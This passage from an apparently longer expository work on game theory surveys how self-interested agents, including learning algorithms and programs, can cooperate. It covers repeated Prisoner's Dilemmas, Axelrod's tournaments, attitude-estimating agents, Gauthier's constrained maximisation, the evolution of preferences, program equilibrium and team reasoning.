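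Some agents cooperate without making this calculation. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models in social dilemmas, found that their cooperation in repeated games did not depend on the discount factor. But the models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against players who had defected in the previous round.

### What the folk theorem allows

Similar threats can support many outcomes besides equal cooperation. Game theorists knew this in the 1950s, before anyone had published it, so they called it the *folk theorem*. James Friedman proved a stronger version, for perfect equilibria, in 1971. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players who are patient enough can sustain in equilibrium any pair of average payoffs that some pattern of moves can produce, as long as each gets more than the 1 it can secure by always defecting.

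Some of these outcomes are very unequal. Suppose Row cooperates in every round and Column defects in every other round, and both will defect forever if either departs from this pattern. Column averages 4 and Row averages 1.5. This is still a mutual gain over the (1, 1) they would get from permanent defection, and Row will keep cooperating if *d* is at least about 0.84. A player may also try to force such a result with an *extortionate strategy*, which ties the other player's gains to larger gains for the player using it.

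Constant defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible for own-payoff maximisers but does not guarantee it, and the theorem gives no way to choose among the equilibria. Damer (2019), in *Cooperation in Games*, finds the standard assumptions unsatisfying because they rule out efficient outcomes in some games with a known end and allow almost any outcome in endless games.

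### When the players know which round is last

A known ending undermines the threat. The online article *prisoners dilemma* gives the example of a 100-round game. In round 100 there is no future to protect, so both players defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning, called *backward induction*, leads them to defect in every earlier round.

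People often don't behave this way. In 1950 Flood and Dresher had the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams play 100 rounds, and both often cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Howard Raiffa ran informal experiments around the same time and found that neither "tutored" nor "untutored" players followed backward induction. In later experiments, people have typically cooperated in the early rounds and defected more towards the end.

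Cooperating at first may be sensible, because the argument against it requires each player to be sure that the other will reason the same way. Suppose a game has ten rounds and the other player either uses Tit for Tat or always defects. An agent that plays Tit for Tat until the last round, and then defects, gets 32 against Tit for Tat and 9 against a constant defector. An agent that always defects gets 14 and 10 respectively. Cooperating at first is worth the risk if the chance of meeting Tit for Tat is above 1 in 19.

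Whether cooperation pays also depends on what players know about when the game will end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) had language models play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here. They cooperated about 89 to 95 per cent of the time through round 15. The first version of the paper compared this with backward induction from a known last round. The second version corrected the comparison, because nobody had told the models when the game would end, and conditional cooperation can be an equilibrium when the end is unknown.

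### When a player makes a mistake

Retaliation also depends on seeing correctly what the other player did. Suppose each move has a 1 per cent chance of being, or appearing to be, the opposite of what the player intended. Two grim-trigger players then have about a 13 per cent chance of getting through 100 rounds without a mistake, and the first mistake ends their cooperation for good.

Tit for Tat can recover from a mistake, but slowly. After one mistaken defection, two Tit for Tat players take turns defecting, and a further mistake can restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. Over a long enough game, they spend equal time in all four combinations of moves, however rare the mistakes are. Each player's payoff then averages 2.25 per round, the same as if both had chosen their moves by tossing a coin.

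A more forgiving strategy handles mistakes better but is easier to exploit. Damer's example is Tit for Two Tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. An opponent who defects every other round never triggers retaliation and averages 4 per round, while Tit for Two Tats averages 1.5.

A player must also know whom to punish. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) studies reciprocating agents only in two-player games, where only one opponent could have defected. In a larger group, a player that responds to a defection by no longer cooperating may hurt those who did nothing wrong.

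### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs. Every program played every other, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The first tournament had 14 entries, and each game lasted 200 rounds, according to *Evolutionary games on graphs*. Anatol Rapoport's entry, Tit for Tat, won. Axelrod then held a second tournament with 63 programs and game lengths the entrants did not know in advance, and Tit for Tat won again.

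Tit for Tat cannot outscore its opponent within a game, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. It won Axelrod's tournaments by reaching mutual cooperation with many different programs. Axelrod attributed its success to never defecting first, retaliating promptly, forgiving, not trying to beat the other player, and being simple to understand.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original code and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63 per cent of the runs. Otto Borufsen's more elaborate variant, designed to break cycles of retaliation, won 31 per cent, so Axelrod could easily have had a different winner. The mix of entries also suited Tit for Tat. When Knight and colleagues added many newer strategies or random mistakes, several lesser-known entries did well.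 The tournaments are good evidence that reciprocity can succeed among programs that mostly reciprocate, but they don't show that any one strategy is best.

### Learners that miss the benefit

An agent that has to learn how others respond may never discover that cooperating would benefit it more. In *Establishing Reputation Using Social Commitment in Repeated Games*, Crandall and Goodrich tested this with a maze in which two agents had to cross to opposite corners. An agent defected by taking the nearest gate, which closed other gates and lengthened the other agent's route. Mutual cooperation was worth 24 to each agent and mutual defection 15. A lone defector got 30 and its partner 8.

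One learner chose its best response to the behaviour it had seen, judging each act only by the payoff in the same round. It learned to defect against Tit for Tat and received about 15 a round. Another learner, which averaged the payoffs from the current round and the next, learned to cooperate with Tit for Tat and received about 22.5. An own-payoff maximiser that ignores how its acts affect later rounds can therefore receive less than one that considers those effects.

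Two learners that each looked one round ahead still ended in mutual defection, and some people exploited this kind of learner by alternating between cooperating and defecting. The learner kept cooperating because this gave it an average payoff of 16, just above the 15 from mutual defection.

Crandall and Goodrich's own agent first ruled out acts that would reward defection or discourage cooperation, and then chose the most profitable of the rest. On average, it took 84 rounds to reach cooperation with a copy of itself and 731 to teach cooperation to the learner that ignored the next round. Everyone in a small, informal group of human players also eventually cooperated with it. But its designers had built in knowledge of which acts counted as cooperative.

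### When no move is labelled "cooperate"

Outside such games, the opportunities change and nobody labels the moves as cooperative or uncooperative. Steven Damer and Maria Gini, computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, designed agents for this harder case. Their paper *Cooperation without exploitation between self-interested agents* describes two agents playing a long series of games, each with 16 actions per player. A computer draws each agent's payoff for each of the 256 outcomes at random between 0 and 1. Both agents know both payoff tables, choose at the same time, see what the other chose, then move on to a new game.

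Tit for Tat can't work here, because there is no earlier move to copy. Judging an opponent by results is also unreliable because, as Damer points out, an opponent who doesn't know what the agent will do may help or hurt it by accident.

Damer and Gini instead describe an agent's intentions by its *attitude*, the weight it puts on the other's payoff. Each agent chooses as if it were trying to maximise

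own payoff + attitude × other's payoff.

An agent with an attitude of 1 gives both payoffs equal weight, one with an attitude of 0 is indifferent to the other agent's payoff, and one with an attitude of −1 cares only about the difference between the two. The agents play a Nash equilibrium of the game with these modified payoffs but receive the original payoffs.

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with attitude *A* values cooperating with a cooperator at 3 + 3*A* and defecting against one at 5, so it cooperates only if *A* is above 2/3. Damer and Gini (2008), in *A Minimally Constrained Environment for the Study of Cooperation*, note that this makes attitudes hard to detect there, since even an agent with an attitude of 0.5 may look hostile. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) reports a similar threshold in simulated agents that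 divide their concern between the two payoffs. Mutual cooperation passed half of all rounds when each agent gave about 0.4 of its concern to the other and 0.6 to itself, a ratio of about 2/3.

The 16-action games offer more ways to be slightly helpful, so a much smaller attitude is enough. Damer and Gini (2010), in *Learning to Cooperate in Normal Form Games*, report that two indifferent agents average 0.80 per game, two agents with attitudes of 0.2 average 0.87, and two with attitudes of 1 average 0.90. An agent facing a friendly opponent even does slightly better with an attitude of 0.1 than with 0. Damer explains that the opponent can then aim for an outcome good for both, without fearing that the agent will choose something slightly better for itself and much worse for the opponent.

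These benefits depend on the kind of game. When each player has only two actions, or when payoffs are drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, an agent facing a friendly opponent generally does better the more selfish it is. Attitudes also require the two players' payoffs to be on a common scale, so the simulation draws both from the same range.

### Estimating the other's attitude

An agent can't simply ask. In the simulations, an indifferent agent gained by claiming to be friendly, and an agent that believed the claim lost. Damer and Gini's agent therefore infers the other's attitude from its actions, using a *particle filter*, a method that represents uncertainty by a large set of weighted guesses. It works as follows:

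1. The agent starts with 400 guesses, all with equal weight. Each guess specifies the opponent's attitude, the attitude that the opponent expects from the agent, and how the opponent chooses when a game has several equilibria.
2. For each new game, the agent works out how likely the opponent would be to take each action if a particular guess were right.
3. When it sees the opponent's action, it multiplies the weight of each guess by the probability that the guess had given to that action.
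4. When too few guesses carry most of the weight, it draws 400 new ones, mostly close to the successful guesses but with some random variation.

For example, if the observed action had a probability of 50 per cent under one guess and 5 per cent under another, the first guess gains ten times as much weight as the second. After two such games the difference is a hundredfold. The agent draws new guesses when the *effective number* of guesses, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, falls below 200. Without the random variation, it would end up with many copies of the same few guesses and could not improve on them.

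Each guess has to include the opponent's expectations because a friendly opponent may still act defensively if it expects hostility. The choice among equilibria also matters, because these games have about eight each, and if both agents choose at random, they lose the benefit of friendly attitudes.

The café's program used the same kind of updating to learn what the bakery wanted. Here the agent already knows what each outcome is worth to the opponent and is learning how much the opponent cares about the agent's payoff.

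Once it has an estimate, the agent sets its own attitude 0.1 higher than that estimate, but keeps it between 0 and 1. An attitude below 0 would mean taking revenge, which would reduce the agent's own payoff. With attitudes above 1, each agent would care more about the other's payoff than its own, and both could lose by trying to make the other take the larger share.

### How well it worked

If two such agents could read each other perfectly, they would go from indifference to attitudes of 1 in about ten steps. With the filter, their payoffs took about 30 games to reach roughly the level of two fully cooperative agents.

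Damer and Gini also tried bonuses from −0.5 to 0.5 in place of 0.1. Any bonus of zero or more led to cooperation and higher payoffs. The result for zero is puzzling because Damer argues elsewhere that two agents that only match each other would each wait for the other to begin. Estimation error may explain it. An agent that mistakes an indifferent opponent for a friendly one raises its attitude, but an agent that mistakes the opponent for a hostile one stays at 0, so random errors push attitudes upwards.

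Damer and Gini (2011), in *Friend or Foe?*, found that the filter's predictions were very accurate after 15 to 20 games against an opponent with a fixed attitude. In these tests, however, the agent used the predictions to choose the action with the highest payoff for itself rather than to reciprocate. The agent could therefore learn an opponent's attitude, but the results are not evidence that being slightly more generous than such an opponent raises the agent's payoff.

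Damer and Gini then let the opponent's attitude and expectations drift by a random amount after every game. The agent's payoffs stayed high even when the drift was large. At the highest rate, a standard deviation of 0.5 per game, its predictions were about as good as those of a predictor that picks the right action out of 16 in 55 per cent of games.

Sudden replacement of the opponent was more damaging. Each game carried a fixed chance that a new random opponent would take over, and learning failed when this chance was above 0.05. At 0.05 an opponent lasts 20 games on average, about as long as the agent needs to learn, while at 0.25 it lasts four. When Damer and Gini combined drift with replacement at chances of up to 0.05, the agent made large prediction errors but still earned more than it would have without learning.

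All of this assumes both agents know both payoff tables. Damer suggests that a similar filter could learn how an opponent values different goods. But an agent that had to learn an opponent's values and attitude together could easily confuse them, because a helpful act may mean that the opponent is friendly or only that the act reduced the opponent's payoff less than the agent thought.

The opponents that changed also did so at random, and none was trying to deceive the agent. An opponent that ignores the agent's friendliness can keep the benefit of the extra 0.1 without giving anything up. The agent loses little, but Damer and Gini concede that it never concludes that cooperation is hopeless and will go on being slightly nicer than its opponent.

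A cleverer opponent could choose actions that look generous but barely reduce its own payoff. Damer (2011), in *Cooperation between Self-Interested Agents in Normal Form Games*, adds that the method can't detect an opponent that cooperates when the stakes are low and stops when they are high. Such an opponent could appear friendly in many small games and then exploit the method's estimate of it in a large one.

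## Can it pay to be an agent that is known to weigh the other's payoff?

Damer and Gini's agent needs many games to learn what kind of opponent it faces, so its method doesn't help two agents who will meet only once. But people often form an impression of each other before they deal. A landlord may waive the deposit for a tenant who seems honest. If others treat an agent better because they can see that it is cooperative, the agent may gain more than it loses by being cooperative, even in a single Prisoner's Dilemma.

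### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier made the best-known argument of this kind in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*. He compared an own-payoff maximiser with what he called a *constrained maximiser*. A constrained maximiser may care just as little about anyone else's payoff, but it is disposed to do its part in a joint plan if the plan is fair and it expects to do better than if everyone acted separately, even allowing for the chance that others won't do their part. (For two parties, Gauthier's test of fairness usually picks the same outcome as Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule.) In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, a constrained maximiser defects on those it expects to defect, but cooperates with those it recognises as constrained maximisers, even if they have already cooperated and can't retaliate.

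Gauthier assumed that people are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not perfectly. Let *p* be the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. If they don't, both defect. Let *q* be the probability that a constrained maximiser mistakes an own-payoff maximiser for one of its own and cooperates while the other defects. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a constrained maximiser expects

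*r*(3*p* + 1 − *p*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*pr* − (1 − *r*)*q*,

and an own-payoff maximiser expects

*r*(5*q* + 1 − *q*) + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 4*qr*.

The constrained maximiser does better when 2*pr* is greater than 4*qr* + (1 − *r*)*q*. Dividing by 2*qr* gives

*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*).

Constrained maximisers do better than own-payoff maximisers only if *p*, the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other when they meet, is high enough relative to *q*, the chance that an own-payoff maximiser exploits a constrained maximiser when they meet. If nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser, *p* has to be just over twice *q*. If they are half the population, the ratio has to be above 2.5, and if they are 1 per cent, it has to be above 51. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, constrained maximisers do better only if they make up more than a fifth of the population. When they are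 half of it, their average payoff is 1.7 and that of own-payoff maximisers is 1.4, but when they are a tenth, the averages are 0.98 and 1.08.

The argument therefore works much better for joining a cooperative population than for starting one. Franssen goes further in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (1994) and argues that it applies only to a single agent entering a population of people who follow fixed rules rather than choosing rationally. The formula does treat *r* as fixed and known to the agent. If everyone is choosing a disposition at the same time, *r* depends on what they choose, and if nobody is constrained, nobody has a reason to be the first.

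### Is it enough to look cooperative?

One objection is that appearing constrained would bring a higher payoff than being constrained. If own-payoff maximisers were as likely to be taken for constrained maximisers as the real ones, *q* would equal *p*, and the ratio would be 1, which is too low for any *r*. With both probabilities at 0.8 and a population split evenly between the two types, the own-payoff maximisers would average 2.6 and the constrained maximisers 1.4.

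Gauthier replied that people are not opaque enough for this, and that constrained maximisers have every reason to get better at spotting impostors, because they benefit from their disposition only if they can. His argument therefore depends on whether detection keeps ahead of disguise, and it gives a sufficiently good liar no reason to be constrained. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, describe how economists met the same difficulty. Robert Frank argued in 1987 that a conscience can benefit its owner if others can see signs of it, but recognised that selfish people might imitate those signs. Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson later argued that every successful signal attracts mimics, possibly in an endless cycle of new signals and new mimics.

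Another objection is that a disposition can be worth having even when it is not worth acting on. Once the other party has cooperated, defecting still gets 5 instead of 3. Gauthier held that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is also rational to act on it, but this seems too strong. A shopkeeper may be safer if robbers can see that he would burn down the shop with everyone inside rather than open the till. If a robber comes anyway, burning down the shop is still a terrible idea. The objection has less force for someone designing a negotiating program, because the designer chooses the disposition and the program then acts on it.

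A constrained maximiser is not the most profitable kind of agent, even among agents that read each other perfectly. When it meets an agent that cooperates with everybody, it cooperates and gets 3, although it could safely defect and get 5. An agent chosen purely for its payoff would cooperate only with those that would otherwise defect on it.

A visible commitment to cooperate with everybody is much riskier. Ao and Wu study people who choose AI agents to act for them. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while other AIs leave the choice open. Some people are selfish, and others are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation. Each person can see which type of AI the other is using, but not whether the other person is selfish.

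Suppose the extra satisfaction adds 3 to the usual payoffs. Without the moral AI, conditional cooperators cooperate only if they make up at least half the population, because otherwise the risk of meeting a defector is too great. With it, some of them start cooperating once they make up more than a sixth. When the other side visibly can't defect, conditional cooperators cooperate too, but selfish people defect. If 40 per cent of people are conditional cooperators, 28 per cent of the population use the moral AI in equilibrium. The average payoff, leaving out the extra satisfaction, is then about 1.3 for conditional cooperators and 2.1 for selfish people.

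Ao and Wu assume that types with higher payoffs become more common. The conditional cooperators therefore become rarer until nobody wants the moral AI. Letting people refuse to interact can prevent this. In one equilibrium, everybody uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't, so selfish people gain no advantage. They still gain one in other equilibria.

### How a visible attitude changes the other side's choices

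Many choices, such as how much to produce, are a matter of degree, unlike the choice to cooperate or defect. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel's *What to maximize if you must* (2007) studies games with such choices in which players can see each other's preferences. It considers families of distortions that make a player maximise something other than its own payoff, such as altruism, spite, overconfidence or concern for status. In almost every game of this kind, and for almost every such family, some amount of the distortion raises the player's actual payoff.

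A distortion changes both the player's own action and how others respond. At a Nash equilibrium the player's action is already its best response, so a small change in it barely reduces the player's payoff, just as a small step from the top of a hill hardly lowers you. The change in others' responses usually affects the player's payoff much more. If a small distortion in one direction makes those responses worse for the player, a small distortion in the opposite direction makes them better.

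Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂, where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are now the quantities they produce, and production costs nothing. A firm with attitude *A* maximises its own profit plus *A* times its rival's profit. The first firm's best response is therefore

*q*₁ = (1 − (1 + *A*)*q*₂)/2.

Solving this together with the same equation for the second firm gives these results:

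| First firm's attitude | Second firm's attitude | Price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| −1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 9/32 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| +1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| +1 | +1 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

(*Consumer surplus* is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. The last row assumes that the two firms produce equal amounts.)

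Here it pays to be hostile. A firm with an attitude of −1 cares only about how far its profit exceeds its rival's, and it produces 1/2 regardless of the rival's output. An ordinary rival that knows this cuts its own output from 1/3 to 1/4, and the hostile firm earns 1/8 instead of the 1/9 it would earn as an ordinary firm. If the rival couldn't see the attitude and kept producing 1/3, the hostile firm would earn only 1/12.

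With a small attitude of −0.1, the firm produces slightly more than is best for it, which reduces its profit by 0.4 per cent. The rival responds by producing slightly less, which raises the firm's profit by 3.4 per cent.

A firm with an attitude of +1 loses the whole market to an ordinary rival. It cuts its output to help the rival, the rival expands, and the firm cuts again, until it produces nothing.

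An attitude that helps one firm can hurt both if they both adopt it. Two firms with attitudes of −1 drive the price to zero. If each firm has the attitude that earns it the most given the other's, both have an attitude of −1/3 and each earns 3/32, about 16 per cent less than if both were ordinary firms.

Friendliness is profitable in other markets. Suppose the firms sell somewhat different products and choose prices rather than quantities. Each sells an amount equal to 1, minus its own price, plus half its rival's price. A friendly firm charges more, and an ordinary rival responds by charging more too, which sends some customers back to the friendly firm. If each firm has the most profitable attitude given the other's, both put a weight of +1/3 on the other's profit, and each earns 15/32 instead of the 4/9 it would earn if both were ordinary. Whether an agent gains from being known to care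 about the other's payoff therefore depends on how the other responds.

Heifetz and colleagues point out that the agent can get this advantage without changing its own preferences, by hiring a delegate whose preferences differ from its own. For example, the owner of the first firm could pay a manager according to how far the firm's profit exceeds its rival's. This works only if the rival knows about the contract and the owner can't change it secretly.

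### Friendship at the customers' expense

When both firms have an attitude of +1, each cares about the other's profit as much as its own, and together they act as a cartel. They raise the price from 1/3 to 1/2, which increases each firm's profit from 1/9 to 1/8 but cuts consumer surplus from 2/9 to 1/8. This is a Pareto improvement if only the firms count, but their customers lose three and a half times as much as the firms' combined gain of 1/36.

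Customers do much better when the two firms are hostile. The firms earn nothing, but consumer surplus rises to 1/2, which is also the highest total that firms and customers together can reach. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, want to help artificial agents cooperate, but note that we generally want firms to compete on price and that collusion between pricing algorithms can be a problem.

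A mutual-gain seeker can do this kind of harm without noticing, because it checks only whether the parties to the deal gain. To avoid the harm, it has to count the customers as parties too. If the customers can't reward or punish it, the selfish argument for friendliness gives it no reason to do so.

### What evolution favours when preferences are visible or hidden

In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied which preferences survive if those that lead to higher payoffs spread. In their model, players can have any preferences over a game's outcomes and are paired at random. If players can see each other's preferences, a stable population must play efficiently, which here means getting the highest payoff possible when both players use the same strategy. If preferences are hidden, a stable population must play a Nash equilibrium of the original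 game.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means that mutual defection can't be stable when preferences are visible. Suppose everyone defects, and a few newcomers arrive who defect on everyone except each other. They get 1 against the others, as everyone does, and 3 when they meet their own kind, so they spread. If preferences are hidden, mutual cooperation can't be stable, because an own-payoff maximiser can enter, defect and get 5 from cooperators who can't tell it apart from themselves. Any stable population has to meet these conditions, but they don't guarantee that one exists.

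Between these extremes, the kind of uncertainty matters more than the amount. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that a signal that fully reveals the other's preferences can destabilise a strict Nash equilibrium (one in which any player who alone changed their action would do worse), even if players rarely receive the signal. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, showed that every strict Nash equilibrium is stable if the signal is almost uninformative, however often players receive it.

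Gauthier's formula helps to explain the contrast. Suppose two constrained maximisers recognise each other only one time in a hundred, but never mistake a defector for one of their own. Then *q* is zero because defectors never exploit them, and they do better than defectors however few they are. Now suppose they guess "constrained" 51 per cent of the time when a partner is constrained and 49 per cent of the time when a partner is not. If both partners act on the same guess, the ratio of *p* to *q* is barely above 1, and constrained maximisers do worse than defectors even if almost everyone is constrained. A cooperative minority should therefore worry much more about trusting defectors than about failing to recognise some fellow cooperators.

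Heifetz and colleagues also studied a game, much like the one between the two firms, in which each player saw the other's bias with some random error. The error had a maximum size, so a player who saw a large enough bias could be sure that the other was biased. Even with this error, unbiased players did not take over the population.

The two theories reach different results for the firms because they allow different preferences. In the first, a firm has an attitude, which puts the same weight on every rival's profit. When both firms adapt their attitudes, they settle at −1/3 and earn less than ordinary firms. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, who rule out inefficient outcomes when preferences are visible, also allow preferences that lead an agent to treat different rivals differently. For example, a firm that only wants to match its rival's output produces 3/8 against a firm with an attitude of −1/3.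 Those firms produce the same amount against each other, so it also earns 3/32. With another firm like itself, it can settle on 1/4 and earn 1/8. Such firms could therefore spread through a population that seemed stable when only attitudes could vary.

Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, simulated a population in which only attitudes could evolve. It began with 10,000 selfish agents playing single Prisoner's Dilemmas. Each agent could see its opponent's degree of altruism, and the two played a Nash equilibrium of the game with payoffs adjusted for their altruism. Agents with higher actual payoffs had more offspring, who inherited their altruism with occasional random mutations. The simulations used the usual payoffs except for mutual cooperation, whose payoff was varied. Cooperation evolved only when that payoff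 was above 4, and defectors took over at the usual value of 3.

This is because, as before, an agent cooperates with a cooperator only if its attitude is above 2/3, but it cooperates with a defector if its attitude is above 1/4, since doing so lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 4. Any agent friendly enough to return cooperation will therefore also keep cooperating with a defector. Agents with attitudes between 1/4 and 2/3 even cooperate with defectors while defecting on cooperators.

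If mutual cooperation gives each agent 4.5, an agent that cooperates with a cooperator gets only 0.5 less than by defecting, and the other gets 4.5 more. The first threshold falls to 1/9, and the second stays at 1/4. An agent whose attitude is between the two will cooperate with friendly agents and defect against selfish ones, much like a constrained maximiser. In the simulations, these moderately friendly agents allowed cooperation to evolve, but it never became stable. They sometimes failed to cooperate with each other, so unconditional cooperators did slightly better and multiplied. Defectors could then spread again, and the moderately friendly agents recovered because only they punished defection.

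### Programs that can read each other

Computer programs could show dispositions in a way that people's faces can't. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two charitable funds that each have $10,000 to spend. Both value spending on global warming at 2 units per dollar, and each values cleaning the streets of its own town at 3. Each fund gets 30,000 units if both clean their streets and 40,000 if both spend on global warming. But whatever the other fund does, a fund gets 10,000 more by cleaning its own streets, so the funds are in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

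Now suppose each fund leaves the decision to a program that can read the other program's source code before choosing. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither fund could do better by submitting a different one. In the simplest cooperative example, each program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both funds submit this program, both cooperate. If one fund submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the fund that switched can get at most 30,000.

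This arrangement is fragile because two programs with the same purpose will defect on each other if one has an extra space in its code. Funds with different causes are likely to have different code anyway.

A program could instead run the other program, see what it does, and copy it. But if both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. Caspar Oesterheld solved this in 2019 with a program that cooperates outright 1 per cent of the time and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations stops after about 100 levels on average, at one that cooperates outright. Every level above copies it, so both programs cooperate. With the usual payoffs, a fund that submits a program that always defects against this one gets 1.04 on average, instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

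Other programs cooperate if they can prove that their counterpart will cooperate. When two such programs meet, each one's choice depends on the other's, but they still cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *S* be the statement that both programs cooperate. If *S* has a proof, each program will find it and cooperate, which makes *S* true. The programs can prove this by reading the code. Löb's theorem states that if a suitable system of logic can prove "if *S* has a proof, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S*. Both programs therefore find a proof of *S* and cooperate, even if their code is quite different.

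Few real agents can meet the requirements of any of these methods. Each program needs access to the code that the other will actually run, and that code must be impossible to replace afterwards. Simulation and proof also take computing time, and the programs must be simple enough for one to predict the other's behaviour. Programs that use different cooperative methods may also fail to cooperate with each other. For example, the program that checks for identical code defects against Oesterheld's program, which then nearly always defects in return.

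Conitzer and Oesterheld add that the theory is unsuitable for some purposes because it leaves the reasoning to the people who submit the programs, who are assumed to be rational. It doesn't explain how an agent could learn to cooperate in this way by itself.

Ao and Wu recount a 2004 result by Moshe Tennenholtz that amounts to a folk theorem for programs, so program equilibrium has too many solutions, as repeated games do. One fund could submit a program that cooperates only if the other accepts a much worse share. The programs can rely on each other because they can read each other's code, but this doesn't determine how to divide the gain. They might still use it to agree on a less destructive way of bargaining (a safe Pareto improvement).

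### Meeting one's own kind

Cooperation can also evolve when agents can't see each other's preferences, if similar agents tend to meet. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, measure this tendency with an *index of assortativity*. It is the probability that an agent of a rare type meets its own type, minus the probability that an agent of the common type meets the rare type. The index is 0 if agents meet at random and 1 if they meet only their own type.

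Suppose each child copies a disposition from one of its two parents at random and then plays a single Prisoner's Dilemma with a sibling. A child with a rare disposition has a sibling who shares it half the time, so the index is 1/2. In a population of defectors, a rare cooperator averages 1.5, while defectors average about 1. This advantage shrinks as cooperators spread, but it lasts until they make up the whole population. If the index were below 1/3, even the first cooperators would do worse than defectors.

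A cooperator does well among siblings because its partner is likely to share its disposition. Neither sibling has to recognise the other's disposition or respond to it. The hostile firm, by contrast, does well because its rival can see that it is hostile and gives way.

Alger and Weibull show that evolution in such a population favours agents that maximise a mixture of their own payoff, given what the other does, and the payoff they would get if the other did the same as they do. The weight on the second part is the agent's *degree of morality*, and the stable degree equals the index of assortativity. When the index is 0, evolution favours ordinary agents that maximise only their own payoff, as in the result for hidden preferences.

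A degree of morality differs from an attitude in that it puts no weight on the other's payoff, but the two can lead to the same acts. For example, two firms with a degree of morality of 1/2 each produce 2/7, as would two firms with attitudes of +1/2. Each firm earns 6/49, about 10 per cent more than ordinary firms earn.

Alger and Weibull mention reasons similar agents might meet, including family, neighbourhood, school, culture and religion, and they treat the matching as fixed. That is reasonable for siblings, who don't choose each other. But if agents choose partners who look cooperative, selfish agents have a reason to look cooperative too, and the index of assortativity will fall if they succeed.

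## Can two agents that cannot communicate act on a bargain they would have made?

When Bill and Rose decide separately whether to hand over a cap, both know they would have agreed to a swap if they could have talked. Some theorists argue that they can still have a reason to do their part in the swap, even if they will never meet again, know nothing about each other's dispositions and have nobody to enforce an agreement.

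### Thinking as "we"

Two people moving a sofa rarely negotiate over who pulls and who pushes. *Unwritten rules* (Misyak, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2014) proposes that people coordinate in such cases by *virtual bargaining*, in which each works out what they would agree to if they discussed it, then does their part. According to World Wide's *Virtual Bargaining*, the summary of a talk on the theory, this works if the bargain is "obvious". Suppose the candidate and the recruiter each had to write down a contract, and she got the job only if the two matched. She might write down the 9 per cent bonus that Nash's rule selects, while he writes down the 7.5 per cent that Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule selects.

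Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed a similar theory, *team reasoning*. A team reasoner asks what "we" should do, rather than what she should do given what the other person will probably do. She finds the combination of acts that is best for the group and does her part in it.

In the game Hi-lo, two players each choose High or Low. They get nothing unless they match, and they do best if both choose High. Even though High looks obviously right, an own-payoff maximiser has a reason to choose it only if she expects the other player to, and he has a reason to choose it only if he expects her to. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, point out that the standard assumptions of game theory don't break this circle. Concern for the other player doesn't break it either. The two always get the same payoff, so mutual High and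 mutual Low are both equilibria however much weight she puts on his payoff. A team reasoner avoids the circle because mutual High is the best thing for the two of them to do.

When Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues ran this game as an experiment, players got 10 for matching on High and, depending on the version, 1 or 9 for matching on Low. Virtually all chose High. This is weak evidence that they reasoned as a team, because a player who thought the other would choose at random would also prefer High, which would be worth 5 on average, while Low would be worth at most 4.5. Gold and Colman object that such a player is inconsistent, since she should expect the other to reason as she does and choose High every time. That is a good objection to a theory of perfectly rational players, but people in a laboratory may well be inconsistent.

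The choice is harder when cooperating is risky. In a *Stag Hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, but either can hunt hares alone. In a version by the game theorist Robert Aumann, each gets 9 if both hunt the stag and 7 if both hunt hares. If they differ, the one hunting hares gets 8 and the other gets nothing. Two people who know that they are both team reasoners hunt the stag. An own-payoff maximiser should hunt it only if the other hunter is more than 7/8 likely to do the same. Aumann argued that talking might not help, because each hunter wants the other to go after the stag, so he would promise to hunt it whatever he planned to do.

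In both games, nobody gains by departing from the best joint plan, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, each player gains by defecting. A team reasoner still cooperates if the team's goal is the highest total. Bacharach extended the theory to cases where a player isn't sure that the other is a team reasoner. His extension doesn't protect a player whose goal is the highest total, because she cooperates even with a defector.

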